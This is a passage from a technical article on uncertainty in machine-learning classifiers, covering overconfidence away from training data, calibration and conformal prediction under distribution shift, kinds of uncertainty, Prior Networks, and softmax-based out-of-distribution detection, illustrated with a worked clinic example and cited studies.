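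The term −|x|²/2 used to cancel, but for cluster B it is now −|x|²/8, so the classifier chooses B in every direction far enough out. For example, a patient at (0, 12) is 8 units above the centre of A and 14.4 units from the centre of B, but the classifier assigns treatment B with 99% confidence.

The clinic would notice a standard deviation of 2 in its records. It would probably miss a wider group with that standard deviation if only one in a thousand B patients belonged to it and the rest had the original spread. There is a 90% chance that 100 records of B patients would include nobody from the wider group, and the recommendations for ordinary patients would be practically the same with or without it. At (10, 10), however, B would still be favored over A by about 190 million to one. Near-certainty in A therefore depends on an assumption about the tails of cluster B that the clinic can hardly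 test with 100 records.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, measure this kind of fragility by how much of the learned distribution could be replaced with something else before the prediction might change. Their method needs discrete measurements, so we divide the clinic's plane into squares one unit on a side. In the square at the centre of cluster A, about 5% of the distribution must be replaced before the recommendation can change. In the square around (10, 10), replacing one part in 10^29 is enough. They also point out that even a classifier that matches the training distribution perfectly offers no way to estimate how far new data differ from that distribution without labelled examples of the new data.

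Different methods also disagree in the empty regions around real data. Hechtlinger and colleagues classified three species of iris by the lengths of two parts of the flower, using a nearest-neighbour method and a support vector machine. Both drew sensible boundaries among the flowers. Away from the flowers, the support vector machine assigned almost the whole plane to one species, while the nearest-neighbour method divided it into an endless strip between two half-planes. Both gave their answers there a probability near one. Small changes to a few flowers could move the boundaries a long way.

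### Guarantees that assume the same source

The classifier can be confidently wrong at (10, 10) even though it is perfectly calibrated on the clinic's own patients. A calibration score is an average over such patients, so, like the training loss, it gives almost no weight to remote regions. Rudner and Toner note that a well-calibrated model is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on data that differ meaningfully from its training data.

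Recalibration has the same limit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for geospatial images, reports expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling on clean images left one model's error on cloud-covered images almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes this to fitting a single temperature to clean images, which provide no information about the clouds.

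Recalibrating a network on familiar inputs can even make its confidence less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several recent image networks are underconfident on familiar pictures, unlike older networks. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on familiar pictures. For another, EVA, it raised the error by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted pictures. EVA's confidence had been too low on familiar pictures but about right on the corrupted ones, and temperature scaling raised it on both.

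Data from outside the original set can improve calibration. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared calibration methods on eight tasks, including mammograms and chest X-rays from other scanners and populations, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* For single models, the most effective step was to include a few completely unrelated images when fitting the correction to the model's confidence. However, methods that improved calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data.

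Conformal prediction guarantees that if the clinic asks for 90% coverage, the returned set of treatments will contain the right one for at least 90% of patients, whatever the classifier. The proof requires the calibration patients and the new patients to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when they all come independently from one source.

A simple version of the method includes every treatment whose probability exceeds a threshold. The classifier is so confident about nearly all of the clinic's patients that the threshold must lie just below 1 to cover 90% of them. A patient at the origin, with a probability of one third for each treatment, gets an empty set. The patient at (10, 10) gets the set containing only A, which looks like a firm answer. Hechtlinger and colleagues criticise conformal methods that rely on p(y|x) because they return the empty set exactly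 where every class is possible. Their own version applies a threshold to p(x|y) for each class and returns the empty set when the input resembles none of the classes.

The guarantee also holds only on average across patients, not for any particular patient or group. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found that the guaranteed coverage held overall on a dataset of skin lesions, but coverage fell below that level for melanoma, the dangerous class, and exceeded it for harmless moles. They then trained tumour classifiers on tissue slides from three clinics. Coverage held on new slides from the same clinics but failed on slides from two others. It also failed when they changed only the proportions of tumour and healthy samples. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage.

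The size of the failure can be hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic and calibrated them on data from its first months. The target coverage was 90%. Coverage was between 84% and 100% on other data from those months, but on later data it ranged from 12% to 100%, depending on the task. Standard tests for a change in the data detected one in all eight tasks, so they did not distinguish the task whose coverage fell by 77 percentage points from the one whose coverage fell by 0.1.

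If the new inputs are a different mixture of familiar ones, statisticians can correct for the change by giving more weight to the old records that resemble them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that this requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same and the old data to cover the region where the new data lie. The clinic has no records near (10, 10) to reweight, so this correction does not work there.

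### When extrapolation is right

A classifier that doubted every unusual input would be of little use. Rudner and Toner make this point about systems that are constantly underconfident in situations they could handle. Li and colleagues argue that many applications need a model to cope with unfamiliar data, such as noisy pictures or scans from a new hospital, and not just flag it. They trained one network normally and another to also be maximally unsure about a collection of unrelated images. The second was better at detecting most kinds of new objects, but its accuracy on altered versions of the familiar ones was more than 10% lower.

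If the clinic's classifier referred every patient more than 4 units from all cluster centres to a doctor, it would refer only about one ordinary patient in 3,000. The rate is this low because there are two measurements and the clusters are tight. In settings where every new hospital's scans differ a little from the training scans, an equally strict rule could refer nearly everyone.

The objection is stronger against refusing to answer than against lowering the confidence. In the model with an "out" distribution, if each treatment is equally likely for outsiders, the most probable treatment stays the same and only its probability falls. The clinic could still note that A is the best guess at (10, 10) and let a doctor decide whether to act on it.

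High confidence away from the data can also be justified by knowledge. Li and colleagues mention convolutional networks, which are designed to treat an object the same wherever it appears in a picture. That design relies on the knowledge that moving a cat across a photograph doesn't turn it into a dog. A doctor could have equally good grounds for recommending treatment A at (10, 10) if they understood why a high second measurement calls for A and knew that a high first measurement doesn't interfere. The classifier's near-certainty has no such support, because the records are also consistent with a slightly different tail for cluster B that would make it just as certain of B.

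## Which kind of uncertainty is missing?

The clinic's classifier gives uncertain predictions for some patients, such as an even split for the one midway between clusters A and C. A doctor should also doubt the recommendation for the patient at (10, 10), but for a different reason. That patient is far from the training data, and the softmax outputs do not reflect this. Malinin and Gales distinguish three sources of uncertainty in a prediction: data, model and distributional uncertainty.

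### Three patients

Data uncertainty, which many authors call aleatoric ("relating to chance"), is the doubt that remains because the classes overlap or the labels are noisy. The patient at (1.73, 1), midway between clusters A and C, is an example. More records of such patients would only confirm the even split. Another measurement might resolve the doubt, as *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating different kinds of uncertainty, points out. In an example from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), two classes overlap on one measurement and separate completely once a second is added. The doctor should therefore order another test. If no test helps, the choice between A and C can rest on side effects or the patient's preference.

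Model uncertainty is doubt about which parameters are right, given limited training data. For a patient at (1.6, 1.25), slightly nearer to cluster A than to C, the ideal classifier gives 88% for A. If the clinic had only ten records for each treatment and estimated each cluster's centre by averaging them, a different set of 30 records would produce a different classifier. In about two thirds of such sets, the confidence in A would lie between 60% and 97%, and in about one set in ten the classifier would recommend C. With 1,000 records per treatment, the two-thirds range narrows to between 86% and 89%. The doctor should not rely on a recommendation based on 30 records and should look for more records of ordinary patients, perhaps from another clinic that treats the same population. More records would not reduce the data uncertainty, because C is the right treatment for 12% of patients with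 these measurements.

Distributional uncertainty arises because the input does not resemble the training data, as with the patient at (10, 10). The doctor should check both measurements for errors and decide without the classifier's recommendation. The clinic should also start collecting records of patients like this one, because more records from the three clusters would not help it treat them. Malinin and Gales call data uncertainty a "known-unknown" and distributional uncertainty an "unknown-unknown". A classifier can learn from its records that two treatments are equally good for some patients, but not which treatment is better for patients unlike any in the records.

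### A layer between the parameters and the prediction

A classifier's output for one patient is a list of probabilities, such as 50% for A, 0% for B and 50% for C. The missing information is how far to trust that list. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. Someone who knows that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and considers every possible bias equally likely, gives the same probability, so we can't tell from the probability alone how much either person knows about the coin.

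Malinin and Gales represent this by treating the list of probabilities, μ, as uncertain too. Let D be the training records and θ the network's parameters. The probability of treatment y for a patient with measurements x is then

P(y|x, D) = ∫∫ p(y|μ) p(μ|x, θ) p(θ|D) dμ dθ

The factor p(θ|D) describes which parameters are plausible given the records, and its spread is the model uncertainty. The factor p(μ|x, θ) describes which lists of probabilities are plausible for this patient under those parameters, and its spread is the distributional uncertainty. The factor p(y|μ) is the chance of each treatment once the list is fixed, and its spread is the data uncertainty.

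The usual Bayesian approach has no middle factor. There, each choice of parameters gives exactly one list for each patient, so the formula shrinks to

P(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Ordinary training goes further and keeps a single θ, which leaves only the data uncertainty. Malinin and Gales instead propose a Prior Network, which keeps the middle factor. They also use a single θ for simplicity, assuming there is enough training data and regularization.

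Integrating over μ turns the three-part formula back into the two-part one and loses the spread of μ. If the resulting probabilities are nearly equal, we cannot tell from them whether the classes overlap at x or the network has no basis for any list of probabilities.

### Softmax as the average of a Dirichlet distribution

A Prior Network needs a distribution over lists of probabilities. The standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which for three treatments has three positive concentration parameters, α_A, α_B and α_C. Its density at μ is proportional to

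μ_A^(α_A − 1) · μ_B^(α_B − 1) · μ_C^(α_C − 1)

The average probability of A is α_A/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the three parameters. Malinin and Gales call this sum the precision. The parameters behave roughly like counts of similar past patients. When the sum is large, the plausible lists lie close to the average. With the parameters (1, 1, 1), every list is equally plausible.

If each concentration parameter is the exponential of a logit, with α_A = e^(z_A) and so on, then the average probability of A, α_A/α₀, is the softmax formula. Any softmax classifier can therefore be read as giving the average of a Dirichlet distribution. Softmax divides by the sum of the parameters, so its output depends only on their ratios. The parameters (98, 1, 1) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) both give treatment A an average probability of 98%, but the standard deviation around that average is 1.4 percentage points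 for the first and 9.9 for the second.

Cross-entropy training doesn't determine the sum α₀ either. If treatment A worked for a past patient, the loss on that record is −ln(α_A/α₀), and multiplying all three parameters by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. That number can be different for every patient.

The clinic's ideal classifier shows how much freedom this leaves. With its logits z_k = 4(u_k·x), the sum of the parameters is 3 at the origin, about 9 million at the centre of cluster A and 2×10^17 at (10, 10). If we read the sum as a count of similar patients, the patient at (10, 10) would be by far the most familiar of the three. Akhavan Attar and colleagues use the logarithm of this sum as their score, so the score also rises with distance in this example.

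The clinic could add −|x|²/2 − 8 to all three logits, restoring the terms that cancelled in the derivation of the ideal classifier. Every softmax output would stay the same, and so would the loss on every record. But each α_k would now equal the density of cluster k at x, relative to the density at its centre. Their sum would be about 1 at the centre of cluster A and 3×10^(−30) at (10, 10), in proportion to the input density. Training cannot distinguish between the two versions of the classifier, although the sum correctly indicates familiarity in the new version and is badly misleading in the original. Malinin and Gales therefore change the loss so that training also sets the sum.

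### Three measures of uncertainty

Entropy and mutual information work for a Dirichlet distribution as they do for a group of networks, with the plausible lists in place of the networks' outputs. The entropy of the average probabilities, −Σ p ln p, reflects the total uncertainty about the treatment. Mutual information, which subtracts the average entropy of the individual lists, leaves the part that comes from not knowing which list is right. Differential entropy measures how evenly the density spreads over all possible lists:

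−∫ p(μ|x) ln p(μ|x) dμ

It is highest when every list is equally plausible, and it can be negative.

For the parameters (1, 1, 1), the average probabilities are one third each, with an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10. Lists drawn from this distribution have an average entropy of 0.83, so the mutual information is 0.27. For (100, 100, 100), the average probabilities are the same, but nearly every list drawn has probabilities close to one third. The average entropy of the lists is 1.095, so the mutual information is only 0.003.

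| Concentration parameters | Probability of A | Entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100, 100) | 33% | 1.10 | 0.003 | −4.5 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 33% | 1.10 | 0.27 | −0.7 |
| (98, 1, 1) | 98% | 0.11 | 0.008 | −7.2 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 98% | 0.11 | 0.08 | −189 |

An output of (100, 100, 100) indicates strong evidence for an even split, as there might be for a patient at the meeting point of three heavily overlapping clusters, whereas (1, 1, 1) indicates no evidence for any answer. Entropy is the same in both cases, but the other two measures differ.

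At a confidence of 98%, mutual information and differential entropy disagree. Mutual information is ten times as high for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) as for (98, 1, 1), which fits the wider spread of the lists, but differential entropy is far lower. When parameters fall below 1, the density piles up at the edges of the range, in this case at lists that give A almost all the probability. This concentration lowers differential entropy, which is normally interpreted as certainty. Differential entropy is therefore a reliable sign of unfamiliarity only if the network produces parameters close to (1, 1, 1) for unfamiliar inputs.

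### Overlapping classes and noisy digits

Malinin and Gales tested the measures on their three Gaussian clusters, using a small Prior Network with one hidden layer of 50 units. They trained it to give a flat Dirichlet distribution for unfamiliar inputs. When the classes were well separated (σ = 1), entropy and differential entropy were both low among the training data and high elsewhere. When the classes overlapped heavily (σ = 4), entropy was high both in the overlap and far from the data, so it did not distinguish the two cases. Differential entropy was low throughout the region of the training data and high outside it.

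In the clinic, too, if each cluster had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, the ideal classifier would assign treatment A a probability of only 69% for a patient at the exact centre of cluster A. A rule that sent patients to a doctor whenever their predictions had high entropy would send even the most typical patients.

In a second test, Malinin and Gales used handwritten digits as familiar inputs and handwritten characters from the OMNIGLOT collection as unfamiliar ones. They measured each score by its AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. On clean images, the entropy of an ordinary network's outputs had an AUROC of 98.8%. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the images, whose pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, during both training and testing. Many digits became hard to read, so the network was rightly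 unsure about familiar images too, and the AUROC of entropy fell to 58.4%. The AUROC of a Prior Network's differential entropy stayed at 99.8%.

These two figures come from differently trained networks, and the Prior Network saw artificial examples of unfamiliar images during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the measure. An ordinary network has no meaningful differential entropy, though, because its training leaves the sum of the parameters undetermined.

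In the same test, mutual information had an AUROC of only 22.3% for the Prior Network with noisy images, so it usually ranked the familiar digits as the less familiar ones. The table above suggests that the network may have given noisy digits parameters well below 1, which would make their mutual information high and their differential entropy very low. So even when the network gives a Dirichlet distribution for every input, the choice of measure can reverse the result.

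Uncertainty scores also do a poor job of separating ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones when the inputs are ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues studied ImageNet pictures that show objects from several classes. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were rightly much less sure about these pictures than about others, since more than one label was correct. But the uncertainty scores separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

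### Is distributional uncertainty a kind of its own?

Many authors use only two categories, calling data uncertainty aleatoric and all uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic. Malinin and Gales themselves note that the Bayesian framework treats distributional uncertainty as part of model uncertainty. A tutorial from Creatis-Myriad (2026), a medical-imaging research group, lists a difference between the training data and the real world as one of three sources of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also counts lack of knowledge about a model's "domain of validity" as epistemic.

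The meaning of "model uncertainty" also varies. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it for doubt about the right type of model, such as whether straight boundaries between treatments are adequate. Malinin and Gales use it for what Hüllermeier and Waegeman call "approximation uncertainty."

The different names reflect a real disagreement about which possibilities count as candidates. According to *JUCAL*, anybody who knew p(y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about x. The clinic's ideal classifier gives the exact p(y|x) for the clinic's population, so by this definition no epistemic uncertainty remains at (10, 10). The doctor, however, is unsure whether the patient comes from that population at all.

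Taking the limited amount of data into account adds almost no doubt about the recommendation at (10, 10). If the clinic estimates its cluster centres from ten records per treatment, only about four in a million sets of records would produce a classifier that ranks another treatment above A there. By this test the recommendation is much more stable than the one for the ordinary patient at (1.6, 1.25). Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw a similar case, in which every straight boundary that fits the training data puts a remote point in the same class. If the models can also have curved boundaries, some of those that fit the data put that point in different classes. In the clinic, a wider cluster B would produce such a curved boundary.

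Epistemic uncertainty can therefore include the doubt about (10, 10), but only if the clinic's candidate models include wider clusters or unknown groups of patients. No set of candidates covers everything that might happen. Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that the two categories depend on the setting, and that changing it can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty and vice versa. They also warn that if somebody might swap the coin for another one between tosses, assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult or even impossible.

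Li and colleagues object more directly to using epistemic uncertainty to find unfamiliar inputs. Epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense shrinks as the training set grows and would vanish with unlimited data from the familiar source, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They trained a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that represents uncertainty about its last-layer weights with a Gaussian distribution. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures, until it did little better than a classifier with a single set of weights.

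Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that disappears with more training data, can contradict the standard measure of it, mutual information. Suppose all the clinic's patients at (10, 10) respond to the same treatment, which is equally likely to be A or B, and nothing in the existing records indicates which. The mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69, and it stays there however many ordinary patients the clinic adds, but a single record of a patient at (10, 10) reduces it to zero.

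Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source can remove and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove. The second part is very close to distributional uncertainty. The division is not sharp, because an ordinary clinic might occasionally see such a patient. But if one record in a million were for such a patient, Young's bound implies that half a million records would still leave at least a quarter of the uncertainty.

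Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two categories are too few for the quantities researchers want to discuss. They note that different papers define epistemic uncertainty by density, information or variance. They add that mutual information only estimates how far the uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be far off. They prefer to start from the decision and measure uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available action.

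Suppose a wrong treatment costs the clinic 10 units and a referral to a specialist costs 1. For the patient midway between clusters A and C, treatment has an expected cost of 5, so the doctor should refer. At (10, 10), the expected cost of treatment A is about 10^(−10), so the doctor should treat. Both calculations rely on the classifier's own probabilities, and Bickford Smith and colleagues say explicitly that an action can be optimal under beliefs that don't match reality. Their approach clarifies what the doctor needs to know, but it cannot add the uncertainty that the classifier lacks at (10, 10).

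### Can methods measure the kinds separately?

Some researchers accept the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in principle but find that current methods fail to separate the two. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Twelve of them produce a distribution over lists of probabilities, and a formula like the one for mutual information turns that distribution into a score for each kind of uncertainty. On ImageNet, the two scores ranked the pictures in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Comparing the scores would do little to help a doctor decide whether to order another test or distrust the classifier.

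Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in ImageNet and so harder to learn from. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. When they paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with an unrelated score, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, the correlation between the two was only 0.15.

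Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, found the problem less severe. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the target values themselves, so they could calculate the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties. These had a correlation of 0.42, so some of the overlap between the estimates was correct. But the estimates were often inaccurate, with rank correlations between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranging from 0.16 to 0.69 across the 17 methods tested. All of the tasks involved predicting a number, so the results may not apply to classifiers.

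Results also differ by task. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), a paper on labelling regions within images, notes that the measure theory recommends for a task does not always work best.

Networks that output Dirichlet parameters have not solved this problem. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) lists Prior Networks among methods whose training objectives have no rigorous link to epistemic uncertainty. In the ImageNet comparison in *probly* (2026), two later Dirichlet-based methods were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar pictures. That comparison reports no results for Prior Networks, but the strong result on noisy digits is weak evidence of how such methods perform on large collections of photographs.

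Researchers often judge an epistemic score by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, which assumes that detecting them is the same as estimating epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues tested this assumption by training models on the chemical measurements of white wines and using red wines as the unfamiliar inputs. As a group, red wines lie far from white ones, and a simple distance to the training data separated them with an AUROC of 98%. The methods that detected red wines well were largely the ones that had estimated epistemic uncertainty well in the main experiments.

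The researchers then limited the comparison to red and white wines at the same distance from the training data. These red wines still had unusual combinations of measurements, and a classifier trained on both kinds of wine could tell them apart with an AUROC of 95%. No epistemic score had an AUROC above 67%, and the ranking of the methods no longer matched their accuracy in the main experiments. Two of the methods that had estimated epistemic uncertainty best performed close to chance.

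## Do large networks and real medical data behave like the example?

If the clinic ranked its patients by softmax confidence, the patient at (10, 10) would look more familiar than about three quarters of the ordinary ones, so confidence would be worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar patients. The same method usually works much better than guessing on photographs and text, but results on medical records are closer to the clinic example.

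### Softmax confidence as a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained ordinary classifiers and gave them a mixture of familiar test inputs and inputs from other sources. They then measured how well the largest softmax probability separated the two groups:

| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on the unfamiliar inputs |
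|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Messages from 15 newsgroups | Messages from 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

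The last two columns can both be high because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The digit classifier's confidence averaged 91% on random noise, but it was even higher on most real digits. A developer can therefore catch much of the noise by setting a very high confidence threshold, even though the 91% is badly misleading as a probability.

Detection was worst for weblogs, which are closest in style to newspapers. The classifier labelled each word with its part of speech, and its average confidence on words from weblogs was 93%.

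In 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* still called this detector a general-purpose baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

### What "far" means for an image

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, try to explain why softmax confidence detects inputs unlike the training data so well when two-dimensional plots suggest that it should fail. In the tests they review, it reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99%, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

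The clinic's classifier computes its logits directly from the two measurements. A deep network first turns the input into a list of features, z, and the logit for each class is the dot product of z with that class's weight vector. Confidence depends on the length of z and on how closely its direction matches the weight vector of one class. Halving the length of z halves every logit, which has the same effect as doubling the temperature.

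Pearce and colleagues argue that training makes the features shorter for unfamiliar inputs. The network learns to respond to whatever separates its classes and to filter out the rest. A picture of a shoe contains few of the strokes that distinguish one digit from another, so its features tend to be weak or to occur in combinations that no digit produces. They summarize the effect in a rough formula for K classes, where s is the length of z and c is the cosine of the angle between z and the closest weight vector:

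confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·e^(−s(1/(K − 1) + c)))

In a ten-class classifier, an input with strong features in a familiar combination (s = 10, c = 1) gets 99.99% confidence. Confidence drops to 76% if the features are weak (s = 3, c = 1), and to 41% if their combination is also unusual (s = 3, c = 0.5). If the features are strong but their combination is unusual (s = 10, c = 0.5), confidence is still 98%.

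The formula assumes that the weight vectors are equally long and spread evenly in all directions. Pearce and colleagues prove that this arrangement minimizes a regularized version of the cross-entropy loss, and they found that trained networks come close to it. The arrangement also makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, because it enlarges the region where confidence is low. To test this, they trained a small network on three kinds of digit with the weight vectors frozen in various arrangements, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy on the digits was about 99.5% in every case, but detection was good only when the vectors were evenly spread or free to train.

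The clinic's classifier already has this ideal arrangement, with three equally long weight vectors 120 degrees apart, so the arrangement cannot explain why confidence fails there. The classifier lacks the filtering, because its features are simply the two measurements. The patient at (10, 10) has an unusual combination, with a cosine of 0.71 instead of the 1 at the centre of cluster A, but the patient's features have a length of 14.1 instead of 4, which more than offsets the lower cosine.

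In a plane, the most obvious way to create an outlier is to move a point further out, which makes its features larger. Pearce and colleagues point out that this does not carry over to images, whose pixel values are bounded, and ask whether a digit with brighter strokes should count as unfamiliar at all. Text cannot be scaled up this way either, and an image or a text is unfamiliar because of what it contains.

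A patient's direction from the origin matters as well as the distance. Suppose the clinic also records 98 measurements that are irrelevant to the treatment, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among its patients. The ideal classifier gives them zero weight. Consider a patient who is 14.1 units from the origin, as far out as the patient at (10, 10), but in a random direction among all 100 measurements. Fewer than one ordinary patient in ten million has irrelevant measurements this extreme. But only about 2 of the 14.1 units lie along the two measurements that the classifier uses, so it treats this patient like somebody near the origin, between the clusters.

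The classifier's typical confidence for unfamiliar patients is about 99%. For a typical ordinary patient, it gives the other treatments a combined probability of less than one in a billion, so confidence separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 97%. The large networks that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested were also highly confident on unfamiliar inputs and even more confident on familiar ones.

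Pearce and colleagues also tested the filter beyond a few hand-picked datasets. They trained a network on digits shrunk to 81 black or white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns of that size. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy but contained recognizable parts of digits.

### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more general pattern in which networks' outputs moved towards the best constant answer as inputs became less like the training data. The best constant answer is the one a network would give if it had to ignore the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this is the share of each class in the training data, which for the clinic would be one third for each treatment.

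"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" tests whether a network's outputs approach a constant as its inputs become less familiar. The tests cover eight datasets of images and text, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The paper measures how unfamiliar a dataset is by how easily a small model can learn to tell it apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the outputs tended to be to the constant.

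Their explanation resembles the clinic with 100 measurements. The weights of a trained layer respond mainly to a few directions. Familiar inputs produce features along those directions, while the features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them and shrink from layer to layer. This leaves the constants that each layer adds, and in the networks they examined, these constants alone produced almost exactly the best constant answer.

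The results of Kang and colleagues do not contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which concerns a single input scaled up without limit. Kang and colleagues used ordinary images and texts, and their theoretical analysis covers only inputs of length at most 1. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to fool the network, and they do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds. Their measure is an average over a whole dataset, so individual inputs can still get confident answers.

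The best constant answer can also be confident. If 87% of the patients in a hospital's records survived, a network that drifts towards the constant will predict survival with 87% confidence for a patient unlike any it was trained on.

Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the loss so that the best constant output is a cautious action. They trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With these rewards, choosing a treatment in the clinic without looking at the patient would earn −2.33 on average, so the best constant action is to abstain. Networks trained this way tended to abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

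### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

The filter does not help if an unfamiliar image contains the features that the network detects. Pearce and colleagues call this feature overlap and compared its effect with that of extrapolation, the problem in the clinic example. They trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. The entropy of the softmax outputs detected these inputs with an average AUROC of 88.4%. A score that estimates how common an input's features are among the training data averaged 92.6%.

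They attribute the 4.2-point gain to extrapolation, together with some overlap between the classes. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, because even a good estimate of the density of the features can't separate inputs whose features coincide. The proportions depended on the data. Extrapolation accounted for more of the loss than feature overlap on greyscale pictures of digits or clothing, but on photographs in 100 classes, feature overlap accounted for 17.5 points and extrapolation for only 2. The classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks that could hardly tell dogs from pictures of those classes is an extreme case of feature overlap.

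A network that had first trained on ImageNet did much better. It was then trained further on one of five datasets (satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers or beans), and the entropy of its outputs detected images from the other four with an average AUROC of 99.5%. The score is this high partly because the datasets look very different from each other. Pearce and colleagues caution that their results cover only unrelated datasets and that confidence may be worse at detecting other unfamiliar inputs.

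In a study from 2020, Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, tested a harder and more practical case, in which the unfamiliar images do belong to one of the known classes. For example, they trained a network to classify faces as male or female using only people aged 18 to 59, and then tested it on younger and older people. The results for three of their tasks were:

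| Task | Unfamiliar images | Error, familiar | Error, unfamiliar | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | People under 18 or over 59 | 2.8% | 14.7% | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Cat or dog | Breeds absent from training | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.010 | 0.078 |
| Four groups of animals | Species absent from training | 10.4% | 29.1% | 0.048 | 0.187 |

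Calibration error rose four- to eightfold on unfamiliar images, so confidence fell much less than accuracy. When the face classifier was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong about someone from an unfamiliar age group as about someone from a familiar one. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar images by only 20% to 37%, because the best temperature for the familiar images was too low for the unfamiliar ones.

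In a fourth task, the familiar and unfamiliar photographs showed the same 20 kinds of object and came from the same website, Flickr. Calibration error was only 0.010 on the unfamiliar photographs, though the network recognized fewer of the objects in them. The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on what has changed in the images.

An irrelevant feature in an image can even raise a network's confidence. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, and tested them on images that contained these artefacts. It also compared each network's output on the same test image with the artefact present and with it edited out. In some cases the artefact made the network more confident, partly because of chance correlations in the training data. A detector based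 on confidence would then rate the image with the artefact as more familiar than the one without it.

Detectors that used the network's internal features were better than confidence at finding the images with artefacts, but worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. This matters for a clinic that wants to avoid mistakes, since a ruler at the edge of a photograph may not affect the diagnosis. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) compared detectors on standard and medical images and found that the performance of some methods varied drastically from one task to another.

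### Records of patients

Medical records resemble the clinic's plane more than photographs do. A record is a list of measurements, and illness or a typing error can put a measurement far outside its usual range.

Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They used 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, with 714 features per stay. About 13% of the stays ended in death. The researchers removed one group of patients at a time from the training data, such as emergency admissions, people from one ethnic group or people with a particular disease, and checked whether the models were less certain about that group than about ordinary test patients.

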